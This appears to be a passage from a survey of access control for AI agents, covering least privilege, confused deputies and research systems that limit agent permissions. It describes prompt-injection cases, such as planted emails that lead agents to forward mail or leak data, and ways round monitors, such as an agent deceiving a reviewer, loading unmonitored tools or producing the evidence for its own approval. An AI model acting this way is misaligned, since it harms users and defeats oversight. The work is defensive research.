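A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its own rights for that person's purposes. The original example is a compiler that overwrote its owner's billing records. In Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler only needed to write to a statistics file, but the operators had licensed it to write to any file in its home directory, which also contained the billing file. In some retellings, the compiler instead needed access to the billing records to do its job.

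In Hardy's version, least privilege would have protected the billing records, because the operators could have limited the compiler to the statistics file. But a customer could still have named the statistics file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler would have overwritten it. Removing every unneeded permission reduces the damage a confused deputy can do, but the permissions it needs can still be misused.

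Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to name files there. It could refuse to write to its own directory, but some users were entitled to write there. The operators added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using the customer's authority or its own. Some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

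In Miller's terms, the customer had no permission to write to the billing file but had authority to do so through the compiler. The stranger in Invariant Labs' demonstration likewise had no permission to read the private repositories but had authority to publish their contents through the agent. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities.

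Capabilities solve Hardy's problem because the compiler's code fixes which file receives the statistics and which receives the customer's output. How an agent uses each resource it holds depends on its model's output, which a stranger's text can influence. Koepe also cites a proof that capabilities cannot prevent every attack of this kind.

### How an agent acts through others

An agent's authority can extend beyond its permissions through the code it writes, the people it informs, and the other agents or services it instructs.

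Suppose an agent may write to a project's files but cannot access the company's customer database. A developer who can access it runs the project's tests on a laptop. The tests include the agent's code, which runs with the developer's permissions and can read the database. Permission to write a file was therefore enough for the agent's code to reach the database, once a developer ran it. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes how a single code change may start with a person's request, come from a model, pass through an editing assistant and automated tests, receive approval, and reach users through automatic deployment.

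People can extend an agent's authority by following its recommendations, even if they never run its code. An agent that may only write reports can recommend a firewall change, and if an operator with permission to make the change follows the recommendation, the agent has caused it. Dykstra warns that people may accept a recommendation before exploring its consequences, or circulate a summary before anyone notices what it omits. Human colleagues often say when they are unsure, but current AI systems write almost as fluently without good grounds as with them, so readers get less warning.

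An agent can also send instructions to another agent or service with broader permissions. For example, an agent that isn't permitted to issue refunds may be able to message one that is. If the second agent complies, the first has effective authority to issue refunds. The second agent's reply may also contain text that the first treats as an instruction. A stranger who can place text where either agent will read it can therefore use that agent to influence the other.

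### A proposal that becomes a deployment

These routes can combine. Suppose a team gives an agent permission to open a pull request (*propose*) and to post in the team's channel (*message*). A reviewer may read the pull request and the message, and may merge the change into the main branch, the official copy of the code. A deployment service may read the main branch and update the live website. The agent has no permission to change the main branch or the website.

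Jaeger (2024), in *Has Access Control Become the Weak Link?*, describes a standard way to analyse such an arrangement. The analyst draws an arrow from a person or program to anything it may write, and from anything it may read to the person or program. This produces the path

agent → pull request → reviewer → main branch → deployment service → website.

The agent can also reach the reviewer through the team's channel. Suppose the agent proposes a change and describes it as a small correction that has passed its tests. The reviewer merges it, and the deployment service publishes it a few minutes later, with no one exceeding their permissions.

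What the agent can cause depends on the reviewer:

| What the reviewer does | Agent's permission to change the website | Topological bound | Behavioural bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges whatever the agent describes as tested | None | Any change | Any change |
| Checks the files and merges only changes to help pages | None | Any change | Changes to help pages |
| Rejects everything from the agent | None | Any change | No change |

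A permission check and tracing the arrows each give the same result in every row. Only the behavioural bound distinguishes a careful reviewer from a careless one.

If the agent's task is to propose a correction and announce it in the channel, the least set of permissions is {*propose*, *message*}. The first three conditions for a useful least set hold, because the job is definite, everyone can tell which permissions are sufficient, and a least set exists. But if the reviewer merges whatever the agent describes as tested, the agent can still publish anything.

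Withdrawing *message* would not help much, because the agent could still write in the pull request's description. In some teams *message* is the more dangerous permission. Suppose the channel also contains a release service that lets anyone republish a chosen earlier version of the website by posting a command. The agent could then restore a version with a known security flaw without involving the reviewer. A permission to comment on issues would not allow this, so for this team commenting is the safer way to announce a change.

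*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) distinguishes nine types of authority, including proposal, approval, veto, execution and evidence authority. Proposal authority is control over submitting a request, which does not by itself mean that anyone will permit the request or carry it out. Execution authority is enough power to bring about a particular outcome. Evidence authority is control over the account of what happened. In this example, the agent has proposal authority. It also has some evidence authority, because it describes its own change and may have written the tests. If the reviewer relies entirely on that description, these two types of authority are enough for the agent to change the website.

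### Necessary permissions that are enough for an attack

Jaeger finds a similar problem in ordinary operating systems. In the early 2000s, self-spreading worms exploited flaws in software that received network traffic. Much of that software ran under an account with full privileges, so a flaw in one program gave the attacker control of the whole machine. Linux developers responded with least-privilege systems such as SELinux, which helped stop the worms. But Jaeger notes that the permissions a program needs "may still be sufficient to compromise the host, directly or indirectly".

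Android phones illustrate the indirect kind. Apps from outside developers often share storage with the phone's system programs. A malicious app can leave a file there that a system program later reads as an update or a setting, or a link that sends the program to a different file. The app needs only permission to write to shared storage, because the system program does the damage using its own permissions. Jaeger cites an analysis that found over 1,000 threats of this general kind in manufacturers' versions of Android, though many of these possible attack paths may not lead to a real flaw.

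Some of those threats come from excess permissions, which policy writers grant to avoid breaking programs. Stricter permissions would remove some of the paths, but programs use many of the others. Multilevel security, a stricter approach that controls the direction in which information may flow, would block communication that ordinary programs need.

Coding agents often face the same difficulty. An agent that has to test its own changes needs permission to run code it has just written. This lets it do anything the account running the tests can do. Developers can give that account less access, but if the tests must use a real database, the agent's code can use it too.

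### A theory of least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that permission reviews miss two features of groups of agents. One is gatekeeping, in which an agent cannot read sensitive data itself but can approve another agent's access to it. The other is composition, in which an agent's reach depends on what the agents it can influence are permitted to do. Parisel proposes "least autonomy" as a design test to use alongside least privilege.

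The model first measures how far apart two resources are in an organisation. It arranges them in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, divisions at depth 1, departments at depth 2 and so on. If D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both resources, and F is a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2, the distance between them is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

Parisel calls this distance the "blast radius". In the paper's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to the Operations division, so D = 1. With F = 1.75, the distance between a sensitive resource in one and a resource in the other is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. If the two resources are in different parts of Finance, D = 2 and the distance is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055.

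The model then draws an arrow from agent U to agent V if their influence score is at least a threshold, θ, and either U can write something that V can read or the two can communicate directly. For a shared resource, the score is the greatest distance between anything U may write and anything V may read. For direct communication, the score uses everything either agent may do. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

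A system satisfies least autonomy if it passes three tests. No agent's effective autonomy may contain two actions further apart than a set limit, τ. The organisation must have approved every arrow. And there must be no "collusion", a term that covers dangerous combinations whether or not any agent intends them:

- **Authorisation composition.** An agent can approve another agent's access and also influence that agent.
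- **Decision manipulation.** An agent can influence the one that approves its access.
- **Cross-domain composition.** A path of influence brings together parts of the organisation that its policy keeps apart.

Parisel's example of decision manipulation has two agents. A requesting agent requests access to a restricted release and writes evidence to a review queue. A deciding agent reads that queue and controls whether the requester gets access. Neither agent has especially broad permissions, and the effective autonomy of each spans a distance of 0.21875, well below the limit of 0.5. But the requesting agent supplies the evidence on which its own access depends, so the pair fails the collusion test, a problem that checking each agent separately would miss.

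Parisel proves that lowering θ or adding agents to a group never removes a finding of collusion, because lowering θ can only add arrows and adding agents leaves the original pair in place. The analysis is also practical to compute, since finding all the influence scores for n agents with up to m actions each takes at most n(n − 1)m² comparisons, or 36,000 for ten agents with 20 actions each. The limit on individual agents is logically independent of the other two tests, because one agent can hold widely separated permissions without influencing anyone.

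Like the topological bound, the model's treatment of authority traces possible influence and assumes nothing about how agents will behave. Parisel presents it as a conservative way to find arrangements that deserve review, without claiming that an attack would succeed. But the threshold can remove real paths as well as harmless ones. If the deciding agent in Parisel's example read a Finance forecast instead of the Engineering document, the greatest distance would fall to about 0.055, below the θ of 0.21875, and the arrow would disappear. The requesting agent would still supply the evidence for its own approval, but the model would no longer flag collusion.

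Parisel acknowledges that the distance measure also gives reading a file and deleting it the same score, because both actions concern the same resource. The model leaves out timing and conditional approvals, and an organisation has to supply the thresholds, the list of approved influences and the boundaries between departments.

None of the three tests refers to a task. A system whose agents are not permitted to do anything passes all three if θ is above zero, so "least autonomy" does not identify the least authority an agent needs to do its job. It sets limits that many different arrangements may satisfy.

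### Bounding authority by what others will do

An agent whose only permission is to write to its user may still have a great deal of authority. If the user manages a company's servers and runs whatever commands the agent suggests, the agent can cause anything the user can. The user can also persuade other people. When all these paths are traced, the topological bound on the agent's authority is almost unlimited, as it is for a search engine or a printed manual. Limiting authority can therefore seem hopeless, and limiting only permissions more sensible.

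Miller answers that this bound assumes the worst about everyone on the path. Security researchers often made that assumption, and some concluded that capability-based systems could not withdraw access, but programmers found a simple way to do it. Suppose Alice wants Bob to be able to use a program called Carol for a while. Alice gives Bob a small program that forwards messages to Carol, and she keeps a switch that turns the forwarding off.

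The path from Bob to Carol still exists after Alice turns the switch off, but the forwarder no longer passes anything along it. Anyone can check this by reading a few lines of code, and the limit holds however complicated or hostile Bob is. *Reasoning about Object Capabilities using Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (Devriese 2016) likewise calls the topological bound "fundamentally insufficient" for reasoning about this kind of code.

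The same approach works for the deployment example. Suppose the deployment service compares each new version with the live one and refuses any change outside the help pages. Even if the agent deceives the reviewer or the reviewer is careless, neither can use this path to change the rest of the website. The team only needs to trust the service and whoever can alter its rules. In general, one dependable check on each path is enough. The release service in the channel is on a separate path, so it needs its own check.

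A bound of this kind is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. Assumptions about a short program are often easy to verify, but the assumption that a reviewer will read every change is weaker, particularly if the agent produces many of them. Dykstra notes that meetings, sign-offs and audits evolved to match the pace of human work, and that agents can produce enough output to overwhelm them. If the reviewer begins approving changes without reading them, the agent's authority grows even though its permissions haven't changed. Assumptions about other language-model agents are also risky, because outsiders can steer those agents through the text they read.

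The objection is most persuasive for agents that only give advice. Employees also have informal influence that access lists don't record, and organisations mostly tolerate it. If no program checks what the user does with an agent's advice, the surest limit on the advice's effects is the user's own permissions.

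## Least privilege defined per task

Checks on other people and programs can contain an agent's effects, but someone still has to decide which permissions the agent should hold. The most common approach is to define them for each task instead of for the agent. When the user makes a request, software works out which permissions it requires, and the agent holds only those until the task ends.

### The case that only the speed has changed

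Supporters of this approach deny that agents pose a new problem of principle. In *The Agent Access Model*, a post on the blog of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that least privilege is as old as access control, and that agents change only "how quickly and often it must be enforced". An organisation may review its employees' permissions every quarter, but if it runs many agents that each exist for a few minutes, it needs software to make the same decisions in real time.

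In Silverlock's example, a finance team's agent fetches a report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary in the team's channel. A person describes the task once, in a template. Each night the system issues a ten-minute credential covering the permissions that are both in the template and held by whoever the agent is acting for. The agent cannot widen this credential while it works. The team needs one template for each kind of task, however often the agent runs.

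The argument is sound for work of this kind. The template resembles Bishop's list for a mail server, and someone who knew the business could have written it before language models existed. But a general-purpose assistant receives requests that no template covers. Silverlock acknowledges that "[s]omeone has to decide what 'least' means", and suggests comparing templates with records of what agents did. A permission that goes unused for many runs may be unnecessary, or it may be needed for a rare recovery. Repeated refusals may mean that the template is too narrow, but an attacker can also repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. Such evidence accumulates only for tasks that recur.

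The per-task definition has wide support. A report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, which grew out of an AI safety meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, lists least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents. It recommends that an agent's capabilities be "scoped to the minimum necessary for its current task and context" and that developers tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity. Defining least privilege per task still leaves open how to find the minimum for a particular request.

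### From a sentence to a policy

To act on the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", the software must first work out what it refers to. The user has named a website, an issue, an operation and roughly what to say, but not the project. GitLab numbers issues separately within each project, so a user with ten projects may have several issues numbered 745. The software must identify the project some other way, such as from the page the user has open.

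It then lists the operations the agent may perform and the arguments allowed for each. An argument is a value passed with a call, such as the issue number.

| Operation | When the policy allows it |
|---|---|
| Open an issue | It is issue 745 in the right project |
| Add a comment | It is on the same issue, it is the first one, and it says that the work is done |
| Anything else | Never |

The policy that Christodorescu and colleagues sketch for this request is looser. It lets the agent write in the issue's comment box but doesn't limit the content or number of comments, so an attacker who took control of the agent could post a hundred. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from shopping. Permission to check out a basket worth less than $50 also lets an agent check out two $49 baskets, so the least-privilege policy has to add "only once".

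The wording of the comment is harder to control. "That we're done" conveys what the comment should say without giving its exact words. A policy that allows only "We're done" would block "The fix is finished", while one that allows any text would let an agent following a planted instruction put private data in the comment.

The system refuses everything the policy does not list, so a missing entry stops the agent's work, and an unnecessary entry lets the agent do too much.

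Finally, software outside the model compares each call with the policy. A prompt that tells the agent to stay within its task cannot enforce the policy, because the agent may read text that leads it to ignore the prompt. A browser agent acts by clicking and typing, and rules about those actions are unreliable because clicking at the same coordinates can do different things on different pages. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from opening the website Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Their system instead checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, because adding a comment sends the same kind of request however the agent reached the page. Someone first has to record what each request does, and the researchers did this by hand for 51 GitLab operations.

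Enforcing least privilege is mostly ordinary engineering once someone has listed what each task permits. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), reviewers write down the permitted actions and resources for each task, and a service checks every call against them. The researchers tested the strictest kind of credential on eight prepared cases, including a stolen credential, a replayed request and an action beyond the task, and the service handled all eight correctly. They did not try to derive the permissions from a user's words, which is the harder part.

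### Who writes the policy

The simplest approach is to have a language model write the policy for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a policy language in which each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to alice. A model writes the rules from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. A logic solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If so, someone has to approve the change.

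Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. The agent did its legitimate work about as well as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The policy the model wrote at the start, with no later changes, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

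These are good results, but they don't show that the policies were minimal. In the AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task. They also approved every proposed change automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver could not have stopped anything. The 1.0% therefore measures how well the model wrote and revised the rules. When the system instead refused every change that widened the policy, attacks succeeded slightly less often.

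Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, are more concerned that an attacker might influence the model that writes the policy. Their system, Conseca, gives the policy-writing model only the user's request and other information the developer trusts, such as the user's address book and folder names. The agent still reads everything. In one test, the researchers planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded to a particular address. An agent without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. An agent using Conseca could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

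A model can also choose from prewritten policies instead of writing rules from scratch. In ceLLMate, a website's developers write small policies in advance, such as "view the shopping basket" or "buy if the total is at most this amount". A model picks the ones a request needs and fills in the amounts, and the user confirms them. On 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, three models from 2025 picked exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in each category.

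Meng and colleagues also ran a test very close to the GitLab example. The user asked the agent to post the comment "we are working on it" on an issue, and the model correctly chose two policies, one for reading GitLab issues and one for writing them. To simulate an agent fully controlled by an attacker, the researchers then ran scripts that attempted twelve attacks, such as deleting projects and adding the attacker's login key. The system blocked all twelve. But judging by their names, the two policies cover every issue, and the model had no narrower ones to choose from, so an attacker could probably have commented on other issues.

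*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the choice of permissions away from the model. It rebuilds a hierarchy of permissions from the OAuth scopes that services already publish, treating a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. It then calculates the smallest permissions that allow every tool call in the agent's submitted plan. The calculation is an integer linear program, which finds the whole-number choices that minimize a weighted total.

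The system made requests take 1–6% longer, according to the paper's abstract (1–7% in the introduction). When the researchers asked language models to choose the permissions instead, commercial models found the minimum 70–83% of the time and open ones 20–34%. The calculation also revealed six real connectors with more access than they needed.

MiniScope determines exactly the least permissions the agent's plan needs, but the plan may need more than the task does. If the agent plans to email the team when a comment would be enough, MiniScope finds the least permissions for sending email. It also cannot grant permissions narrower than the service's own scopes.

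Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that dividing scopes more finely would never be enough. A bank that uses OAuth can ask whether an agent may make transfers, but not whether it may transfer $100 to Bob. There are too many combinations of amount and recipient to list as scopes, and some values don't exist until the work is under way. Their system, PAuth, authorises exact operations instead.

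Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the request so that the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive it. Each bank uses its own model to translate the request into a short program, and ordinary software extracts from that program the calls the bank should expect. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure. When the agent asks Chase to pay $300, Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000 and that $300 is a quarter of it, and makes the payment. If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

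Sharma and colleagues tested 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient. PAuth authorised 71 of the tasks without asking the user anything, and all 100 after the researchers reworded the unclear ones. It stopped all 634 other calls. However, PAuth reduces privacy because every service involved sees the whole request. That hardly matters for a comment on GitLab, but a user who asks an agent to reschedule a medical appointment around a work meeting may not want their employer's calendar service to learn about the appointment.

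### Guessing what the user meant

The high scores come mostly from clear requests. Meng and colleagues took their tasks from an existing benchmark and added missing details, and their system refuses "purchase a coffee maker" because the user has not named a shop. Sharma and colleagues assume that requests are unambiguous. One request in their test originally asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and the reworded version names two channels. The researchers could name the channels because they had the answer, but a real user might not know them, which may be why the user asked an agent.

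The PAuth paper replies that ambiguity is a separate problem, since even a clear request to send Bob $100 currently requires permission to send any amount to anyone. This is correct, and PAuth is a good answer to the complaint that systems cannot enforce a known least set of permissions, but it does not help someone who does not yet know what that set is.

Conseca illustrates this guessing. Alice asks her agent to answer any urgent work emails, and the policy model allows it to send mail only to addresses at her company, with the word "urgent" in the subject. This policy is too narrow because it stops the agent from replying to a message headed "Server down", and too broad because it lets the agent write to any colleague about anything if the subject contains "urgent". Tsai and Bagdasarian call it a fundamental limitation that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the user's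 preferences, social norms and the steps the task requires.

People can review such policies, but errors are easy to miss. Two of the PAuth researchers inspected the rules for all 100 tasks and found them faithful. In one task, the user has a new landlord and asks the agent to update the rent payment. The rule allows the update only if a scheduled payment already goes to the new landlord's account, although an existing rent payment would normally go to the old landlord. The simulated bank's records presumably met this condition, since the task passed, but a real bank's might not.

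Some requests have no single correct policy. If the user writes "let the team know that issue 745 is done", either a comment or a chat message would do, and a model that allows only one of them makes that choice for the user.

### The follow-up request

People rarely stop at one request. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine that the user next types "summarize issue 745 for me". The agent has already opened the issue, so the text it is working from may include something a stranger wrote. The new task requires permission to read but not to comment. If the system adds the new permission to the old ones, the agent keeps the ability to comment, which it no longer needs. The system can avoid this by replacing the old permissions with the new one.

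Replacement is harder when the request depends on what the agent has read. Suppose the user then writes "now do the same for the issue it depends on". The number of that issue appears only in the description of issue 745, which a stranger may have written. A policy model that sees only the user's words cannot fill in the number. If it also reads the description, it can find the number, but whoever wrote the description can mislead it. Erasing the context and starting again is safe, but the agent then no longer knows what "it" refers to. ceLLMate avoids this problem by handling only single requests.

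*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) proposes a long-lived agent that remembers the user's preferences and creates a temporary agent for each task. The temporary agent receives only the information the task needs, interacts with the outside world, and disappears when the task ends. A filter checks its answer before passing it to the long-lived agent. Any planted instruction disappears with the temporary agent unless it gets through the filter as part of the answer.

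With this design, the first temporary agent would need to pass on only the number 812. A number cannot contain an instruction to leak a password, but it may still be the wrong number. PAuth offers a way to check it. Its agent can rewrite a request to include a value it has looked up, highlighted in the text, and the user confirms the new version. The user could read "Summarise issue 812" quickly, but would need to see the issue's title to know whether it was the right one.

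### When the policy is too narrow

A strict policy sometimes stops legitimate work. Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 office tasks and ran each five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any policy and 12.0 with Conseca. A fixed policy that banned only deletion averaged 12.2 but did not stop the agent from forwarding the security emails. In some of the failures under Conseca, the agent tried to create an empty file before writing a summary into it. The policy granted enough permissions to complete the task, but it refused this step because the task did not strictly require it, and the agent could not find another way.

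If the policy is too narrow, the system can stop or ask the user. PAuth always asks, so each of the 634 calls that Sharma and colleagues report as blocked produced a question for the user. If PAuth's users approved these calls at the same rate as coding-agent users, who accepted 93% of permission prompts, about 590 would go ahead.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. PAuth asks whether to transfer $301 to a named account, which is much easier to judge than whether an agent may make transfers. The 93% figure also doesn't show how many approved prompts users should have refused. If nearly all the requests were reasonable, users were right to approve nearly all of them. But someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to read the next one carefully. Silverlock compares this with Windows' User Account Control, which asked people to confirm so many actions that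 they stopped paying attention.

Designers can reduce how often agents ask users for approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy changes would have needed approval, because the rest allowed nothing new. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the simulated user. Silverlock would not let anyone widen a task that is already running. A user who wants the agent to do more has to start a new task. Otherwise, users approve only templates and a few high-risk actions that the templates already include. This protects users from their own habits, but it would be irritating in open-ended work, where the agent keeps discovering what it needs.

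### Which conditions the task restores

The first condition for a useful least set is that someone has fixed the job before granting permissions. Defining permissions per task restores this condition when the request states the job, but some requests only say where to find it. In the main example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in Alice's email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy can allow only a search for that email. Alice's list then asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, which requires more permissions. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also require more. Both arrive as text in an email, so the system cannot tell from the original request which to allow, and someone has to decide while the task is running.

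The second condition, that someone can tell which sets of permissions are sufficient, holds for many clear requests. Models usually find a sufficient set, especially when choosing from a prepared list, and they make fewer mistakes when the user names the object and the operation. Their mistakes on vague requests are harder to count because the test's designers have to decide what the user meant.

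Defining privilege per task does not guarantee the third condition, that one sufficient set lies inside all the others, so designers have to arrange it. Meng and colleagues write that without an ordering of policies, "'least privilege' is undefined". They require the policies for a website to form a partial order, in which one policy ranks below another if it allows only some of the other's actions. But any collection of different policies meets that requirement. If a website has only two policies, one that allows commenting and closing issues and another that allows commenting and editing them, neither ranks below the other, and there is no least policy for an agent that only has to comment.

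A stronger requirement would guarantee a least choice for any fixed list of actions. For every action, the website must have one policy that allows it and is contained in every other policy that allows it. The system can then choose that smallest policy for each action. Any other adequate choice must allow each action through a policy that contains the smallest one, so the system's choice is the least. A developer who writes a separate policy for each action meets this requirement automatically. If different lists of actions could fulfill the user's request, however, there may still be no least choice.

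The fourth condition, that limiting the agent's permissions limits what it can bring about, holds only in part. Shi and colleagues left two attacks out of their AgentDojo test because they persuade the agent to book a different hotel, which the task's permissions allow. PAuth comes closest to restoring the condition when the request specifies every value, as a payment request can. ceLLMate does not check the content of comments an agent is allowed to post. An agent allowed only to post one comment on issue 745 can still falsely report that the work is done, and a colleague who believes the comment may release the software.

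## Least privilege defined per step and per goal

An agent that posts a comment on issue 745 needs permission to comment for only a second. A per-task policy grants that permission for the whole task, including while the agent reads text that strangers wrote. Some researchers therefore define least privilege for each step instead. Others work on agents that pursue one goal for days or weeks. The permissions these agents need change so much that any set a user chooses at the start becomes too narrow or too broad.

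### Filtering tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides at every step which tools an agent can use. Before deployment, the system analyses the agent's code and runs the agent on test prompts to list its tools. A language model then labels each tool by risk, which by default is low for tools that only read and high for tools that change something.

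At each step the agent proposes one or more tool calls, and the system applies a simple rule:

- If the agent proposes only low-risk tools, it can use any low-risk tool.
- If it proposes only high-risk tools, it can use those and no others.
- If it proposes both kinds, it can use only low-risk tools and must propose the rest again later.

Another model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the request and the progress so far, but not the agent's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. The summary draws on tool results, however, so an instruction planted in them could still influence it.

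Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, which Shi and colleagues also used. With an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the most effective type of attack succeeded 24.3% of the time without any defence and 2.3% with AgenTRIM. When there was no attack, the agent completed 77.1% of its tasks with AgenTRIM and 71.1% without it. Each task took nearly twice as long with AgenTRIM and cost about twice as much.

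Most of the successful attacks came from a single planted instruction to visit a website. Visiting a page requires only a reading tool, so the call never went to the judge, and the attack worked about half the time. Reading can do harm too, since an address can carry private data to an attacker, as in the ping attack on Claude Code. Betser and colleagues suggest that organisations with confidential data label some reading tools as high-risk, but the agent completed far fewer tasks when the researchers labelled every tool high-risk.

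### What a step needs

When the agent proposes a high-risk call, AgenTRIM uses that proposal to determine what the step needs. If a step is one chosen call, its least set of permissions is always the permission for that call. This is true even of harmful calls, such as deleting a repository, which requires only permission to delete that repository.

Least privilege is easy to define for a single step, but the definition does not distinguish good steps from bad ones. In AgenTRIM, a judge does that by comparing the call with the user's request. A system that filters by step still has to determine what the task requires, so the difficulties of defining least privilege per task remain.

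Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, try to work out what a step needs without relying on the agent's proposal. They describe each tool with a contract that lists the facts that must hold before its use, the facts it makes true, its risk level and any authorisation it requires. The goal is also a fact, such as "email sent". Software searches for a chain of tools that leads from the current facts to the goal, and shows the agent only the next part of that chain. It chooses the chain with the lowest score:

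score = number of tools + λ × (total risk penalty)

The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes risk. With the default λ of 2, a single high-risk tool scores 9, so the search would instead choose a chain of up to eight low-risk tools that reaches the same goal.

Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The chain is to search for the email, read it, draft a reply and send it. The sending tool stays hidden until "recipient confirmed" is among the facts. If the user asks only for a summary, the chain doesn't include sending. An instruction in Dana's email to forward it to a stranger then fails, because the agent has no tool that can forward it.

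Iyer and Babu built 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools. They first replaced the language model with a simple program that obeyed any planted instruction if the tool it named was visible. Every attack succeeded when all the tools were visible, and 25% succeeded when the software hid every tool outside the shortest chain. Adding the risk penalty and the authorisation requirement reduced this to zero, and the agent still completed every task. The attack success rates were also 25% and zero with seven language models.

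These results mostly confirm that the filter works as designed. The 25% figure is the share of the 80 attack tasks into which the researchers built a dangerous shortcut. Attacks also succeeded 25% of the time when planted text could set the authorisation fact, so the protection depends on who can set such facts. In the benchmark, approval to delete an email comes from the tool that reads it. A real system would need better evidence that the user wants the email deleted.

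The method also needs someone to have already stated the goal as a fact. The request "Let the team know that issue 745 is done" has two possible chains, one ending in a comment and the other in a chat message. If both tools have the same risk level and the chains are equally long, the scores tie, and the software must break the tie arbitrarily.

### Harmless steps and harmful sequences

An agent that holds one permission at a time can still use 40 permissions in 40 steps. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a three-step attack in which an agent reads a file of credentials, encodes its contents as plain text, and sends some text to a web address. Each step is harmless alone, and programmers do all three every day. Yang's system therefore checks each action and also tracks the order of actions in a session to look for dangerous chains.

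Withdrawing permissions after each step does not solve this problem, because the agent keeps what it has read. In Invariant Labs' staged attack, a per-step filter could have removed the reading tools before showing the agent the pull request tool, but the private material would still have been in the model's input.

Iyer and Babu acknowledge that a tool that is safe alone can be dangerous in combination with others, and that their risk levels do not capture this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviews 89 sources, lists "aggregation bounds", or limits on the combined effect of many permitted calls, as one of two main unresolved gaps.

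### When an agent changes after the user approves it

Suppose a user asks an agent to keep a project's tests passing until the next release. The user has not specified how, and the agent may change over the weeks. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* describes a coding agent that a user has authorised to diagnose a failing test. The agent might save untrusted tool output as a rule for future work, replace a local test with one that uses the network, or hand the next phase to another agent. If the permissions stay the same after such a change, they belong to an agent that the user never evaluated.

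The paper calls this the problem of authorization continuity: when does an old grant still cover an agent that has changed? Under its proposal, each grant fixes three things:

- a ceiling, which is the full set of effects the agent may ever cause under the grant;
- a smaller set of effects that is active at the start;
- a list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive.

The active set can shrink at any time. It can grow only on evidence that the grant specifies, and never beyond the ceiling. If software proposes a new active set P and the ceiling is B, the agent gets P ∩ B, the part of P that lies inside B.

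If the agent changes in a way that is not on the list, a monitor outside the agent suspends the grant before the next protected action. For example, if the agent switched to another company's model, its permissions would stay the same, but it would no longer be the agent the user approved.

The permissions an agent needs can also change while the agent stays the same. For example, when it moves from testing a fix to publishing it to a shared repository, it needs permission to change the shared copy. A monitor that watched only for new tools would miss this, so the paper also counts a new phase of the task as a change.

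The main result is that no change can push the agent's effects above the ceiling, given four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
2. An action never does more than the monitor believes it will do.
3. All active permissions, including any the agent delegates to other agents, stay inside a ceiling that the user issued.
4. The agent cannot alter the monitor.

The proof is a chain of inclusions:

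actual effects ⊆ effects the monitor checked ⊆ active set ⊆ ceiling.

The proof is short, so the result is only as good as its assumptions. In the paper's example of an action that can do more than the monitor accounts for, the agent's software loads a new network tool without updating the monitor. The agent then runs the project's tests, which the monitor allows, but the tests now send their output to an outside server. The monitor has followed its rules correctly using out-of-date information, and the agent can repeat the action any number of times.

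The paper also criticises the common advice to give agents more autonomy as they prove reliable. An agent that earns permissions by passing tests may be able to influence the tests. If it can produce all the required evidence itself, a cautious user should assume it can reach the ceiling. A tighter limit needs evidence the agent cannot produce, such as an outside audit or a person's signature.

This approach does not identify the least set of permissions for a goal, and such a set may not exist. Software that simply adjusted permissions to the agent's changing needs would depend on the agent's own state and plans, so an attacker who had altered the agent could obtain more permissions. The user therefore has to fix the ceiling in advance, and the paper gives no general method for choosing it. A ceiling that allows every way of keeping the tests passing may be very broad.

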